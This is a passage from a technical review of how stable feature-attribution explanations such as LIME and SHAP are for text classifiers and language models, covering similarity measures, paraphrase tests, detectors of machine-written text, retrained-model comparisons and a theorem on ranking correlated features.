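| 4 | choking | eat | 3/4 |

*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) is a weighted average of the shares in the last column:

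RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (share in common among the top d words)

The setting p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the top word matters most. With p = 0.9, they are almost equal. The weights of a short list don't add up to 1, so the RBO values below are divided by the sum of the weights, which gives identical lists a similarity of 1.

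*Synonym weighting* gives partial credit when a word's replacement has a similar meaning. The last column below uses an invented similarity of 80% between "vomit" and "puked".

| Measure | Similarity | With synonym weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ranks with the same word | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Jaccard index | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

If a similarity below 0.5 counts as unstable, the first measure calls this explanation unstable and the others call it stable.

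The 2025 paper reports the same pattern for LIME on DistilBERT. The table shows, for each measure, how often a search found a rewording of the symptom descriptions that pushed the similarity below 50%.

| Measure | Successful attacks | Still successful with synonym weighting |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (total number of places words moved) | 92% | 0% |
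| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |
| Jaccard index weighted by importance | 2% | Not tested |

Across two datasets and four thresholds, attempts to change LIME's explanations by rewording the text had a success rate of 95% to 100% when measured with Kendall's tau and 0% to 14% with the weighted Jaccard index. LIME can therefore appear either highly unstable or nearly immune to rewording, depending on the measure used.

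The paper's formula for Kendall's tau counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words, whereas the usual version compares the order of each pair of words. Moving the last word of a five-word list to the top changes the word at every rank but leaves six of the ten pairs in the same order. Burger and colleagues conclude that this measure mostly picks up LIME's own randomness, which makes it useless for studying the effect of rewording.

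Synonym weighting makes the comparison fairer, since a replaced word can't appear in the new explanation under its old spelling. But the last column covers only attacks that had already succeeded under the unweighted measure, so its figures could only stay the same or fall. A search guided by the synonym-weighted measure might find other successful rewordings. The paper also estimates similarity of meaning from word embeddings, which can score unrelated words as partly similar.

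The best measure depends on how the explanation will be used. RBO with a low p suits a user who acts only on the top word, while the Jaccard index may suit someone who reads the top ten as a set. A stability figure means little unless the paper also reports the figure for a plain rerun under the same measure.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Most of these tests use tasks like sentiment analysis, where people already know which words should matter. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) studies a task where people lack this knowledge. It compares SHAP (the PartitionSHAP version), LIME and Anchors on 305 documents and three detectors. Two detectors are fine-tuned RoBERTa models. The third, DetectGPT, judges a text by making random changes to it.

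The first two rows of the table show Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Test | SHAP | LIME | Anchors | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs on the same text | **0.695** | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
| Texts with one token replaced, same prediction | **0.596** | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| New ending scores higher after it changes the prediction | **77%** | 59% | 29% | 50% |

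SHAP's 0.695 averages very different results across detectors. Its repeated explanations agreed perfectly for the two RoBERTa detectors, so the average implies agreement of only about 0.09 for DetectGPT. This version of SHAP uses no random sampling, so the disagreement on DetectGPT must come from the detector. To save time, Schoenegger and colleagues had reduced DetectGPT's random changes from 100 to five per text, which probably made its output noisier.

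LIME and Anchors were at a disadvantage because both ran with limited computation. LIME used 1,000 samples for the RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, both well below its default. Anchors often failed to finish within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the required precision to 0.75 and allowed at most 200 samples per candidate. The figures show what users can expect at these settings. Even with these limits, each LIME explanation took about 30 seconds and each anchor about five minutes on the RoBERTa detectors.

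LIME's explanations agreed more across edited texts (0.394) than across repeated runs on the same text (0.136). Editing a text can't make LIME's sampling more consistent, so the two rows probably aren't comparable. The edited-text test scores only the parts the original and edited texts share, which may explain some of the gap.

The last row tests whether explanations change when they should. A language model rewrote the end of each document until the detector's answer changed. The new ending must have caused the new answer, so its words should have higher average scores than the words that stayed the same.

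People don't necessarily notice instability. In a study with 36 participants, LIME's explanations got the highest ratings for usefulness, but the participants who saw them became worse at predicting the detector's outputs, with accuracy falling from 74% to 64%. Accuracy rose slightly with SHAP and Anchors, but not significantly. LIME showed only ten words while SHAP scored every word, so the ratings may partly reflect a preference for short explanations.

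### Paraphrases and repeated text in 2026

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, replaced about 20% of words with synonyms from a dictionary database. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between SHAP scores. For BERT on film reviews, this average fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945, which was statistically significant (p = 0.021). RoBERTa and DistilBERT showed similar declines.

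However, Sakib and colleagues compared different texts that have the same label, first in their original wording and then paraphrased, rather than comparing each text with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews can praise entirely different things, so their explanations need not match, and the similarity was already low before paraphrasing. The drop shows that paraphrasing made the explanations of different reviews slightly less alike, but not how much it changed any one explanation.

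Prompts for large language models often repeat themselves, because retrieved documents overlap and users restate instructions. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that this repetition makes attribution scores shift when someone rewords or reorders the prompt, even if the output stays the same. Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides, then rescales the scores to sum to 1.

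RISE prevents an instruction from gaining importance through repetition, but it can also give a repeated instruction a score of zero when the instruction still affects the output. If a prompt contains "Answer in French" once and nothing else in it suggests French, the instruction gets a high score. If someone pastes it in a second time, neither copy adds anything to the other, so both get zero, although the model still answers in French because of them.

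Sengupta and colleagues prove that exact duplicates both get a score of zero. They also state that adding redundant text doesn't change the scores of the original parts, but this can't be true when the added text exactly copies a part that had a positive score. With Shapley values, each copy in this example would get half the credit, so the instruction's total would stay the same. It therefore makes sense to add up the scores of repeated text before judging whether the explanation has changed.

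There is still little evidence on how stable explanations are for large generative models. The most direct result is the high rank correlation between HETA's scores for active and passive versions of a sentence. Nearly all the detailed measurements come from BERT-family classifiers, which are far smaller and return a single label.

### A retrained model with the same predictions

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* compares pairs of models trained on the same data. Each model has a pretrained network (the encoder) and a few new layers that choose the label. The two models in a pair start with the same encoder but different random values in the new layers. The paper tests four encoders on each of four datasets, for a total of 16 cases.

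The two trained models gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the texts, and the comparison covers only those texts. A third, "untrained" model was a copy of the first with its top layers replaced by random ones. An explanation of the first model should be much more similar to the second model's explanation than to the untrained model's.

| Method | Top-25% overlap, two trained models | Top-25% overlap, trained and untrained | Cases where the two overlaps differ by at most 10 points |
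|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |

The overlap is the Jaccard index, which would be about 14% for random picks. Only SHAP clearly distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, plain gradients selected the same eight tokens for both models, including "down" and "shares" but also the comma and the full stop.

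"Untrained" is a misleading name, though, because the encoder wasn't randomized. It kept what it had learned about language in pretraining and, in some cases, the changes that training on the task had made to its last two layers. The second trained model shared the original encoder but could have different values in those two layers, so in that respect it could differ more from the first model than the untrained version did.

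Gradients pass through the encoder on their way back to the words, so the high overlap may show that the encoder responds strongly to certain tokens whatever the top layers do. The top layers determine whether a headline is classified as positive or negative, so a user still can't learn much about that classification from an explanation that barely changes when those layers are randomized.

The paper also removed the top-ranked words until each model changed its answer. For BERT on short film reviews, this meant removing 26% of the tokens when SHAP scores from the untrained model ranked them, and 49% when random scores did. The authors count it as a failure that explanations of an untrained model beat random ones, but an untrained network still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find them. The result shows that beating random scores on a removal test isn't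 evidence that a model learned anything sensible.

The overlap of only 56% to 68% between the two trained models is harder to explain. Plain gradients overlap by 68%, and since they have no randomness of their own, the remaining 32% must come from differences between the models. SHAP overlaps by 65%, but it used a random sample of about 2,000 subsets per text, and the paper doesn't report how much its scores changed on a rerun, so some of the remaining 35% is probably noise.

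The paper calls the two trained models almost functionally equivalent because they agree on most labels. Fully equivalent models would give the same output for every possible input, and Integrated Gradients would give them identical scores because it depends only on the function a network computes. The 56% overlap therefore shows that the models differ, at least on the inputs between the baseline and the text.

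The authors suggest redundant wording as one cause and the strange inputs that removal creates as another.

### Why correlated features can't have one stable ranking

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this problem into a theorem about feature rankings. The theorem concerns three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
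- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in some order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the model's output.)

The proof assumes only that training can produce two models that differ in which of two features they rely on more. Suppose model A relies more on "dull" and model B relies more on "slow". A complete ranking must put one of them first, say "dull". A stable ranking must then put "dull" first for model B too. But a faithful ranking for model B puts "slow" first, so no ranking can have all three properties.

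The paper calls its proof deliberately simple. Its harder claim is that such pairs of models are unavoidable when features are correlated. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training process treats them alike, swapping their roles in a model gives another model that is just as accurate. Random training should rank each feature above the other half the time. In the paper's example of a credit model, retraining changes whether income or the debt-to-income ratio looks most important about half the time, so a rejected applicant could be given a different main reason for the rejection because the random seed changed.

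A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The same paper's formula for how unevenly a model treats two correlated features is less reliable. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the model will use one feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but in the paper's experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

SHAP's word rankings for models A and B can differ even if each ranking describes its model correctly.

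The proposed remedy, DASH, averages the absolute values of each feature's SHAP scores over many retrained models and allows ties between features. The recommended minimum is 25 models. A suggested test for each pair of features divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error. Suppose the difference averages 0.02 over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so the result is 1.0, below the 1.96 needed to treat the order as reliable.

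DASH's average may not describe the single model that a user usually wants to understand. If "dull" has an importance of 0.6 in model A and "slow" has zero, and the reverse is true in model B, DASH gives both words 0.3. That is a fair summary of what this kind of model learns from the data, but it is wrong about both A and B. Training 25 copies is also realistic for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

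The theorem is about a feature's overall importance in a model, not its score in one text. The short proof still works for a single review if two models rank its words in opposite orders. It's less certain that training must produce such models, because the argument for that requires interchangeable features, and the paper lists built-in preferences for certain features as an exception. "Dull" and "slow" already have different embeddings when a pretrained model begins training on reviews, which could favor one of them every time. The paper includes an experiment on attention in language models, but describes it as preliminary and doesn't present it as a formal extension of the theorem to text.
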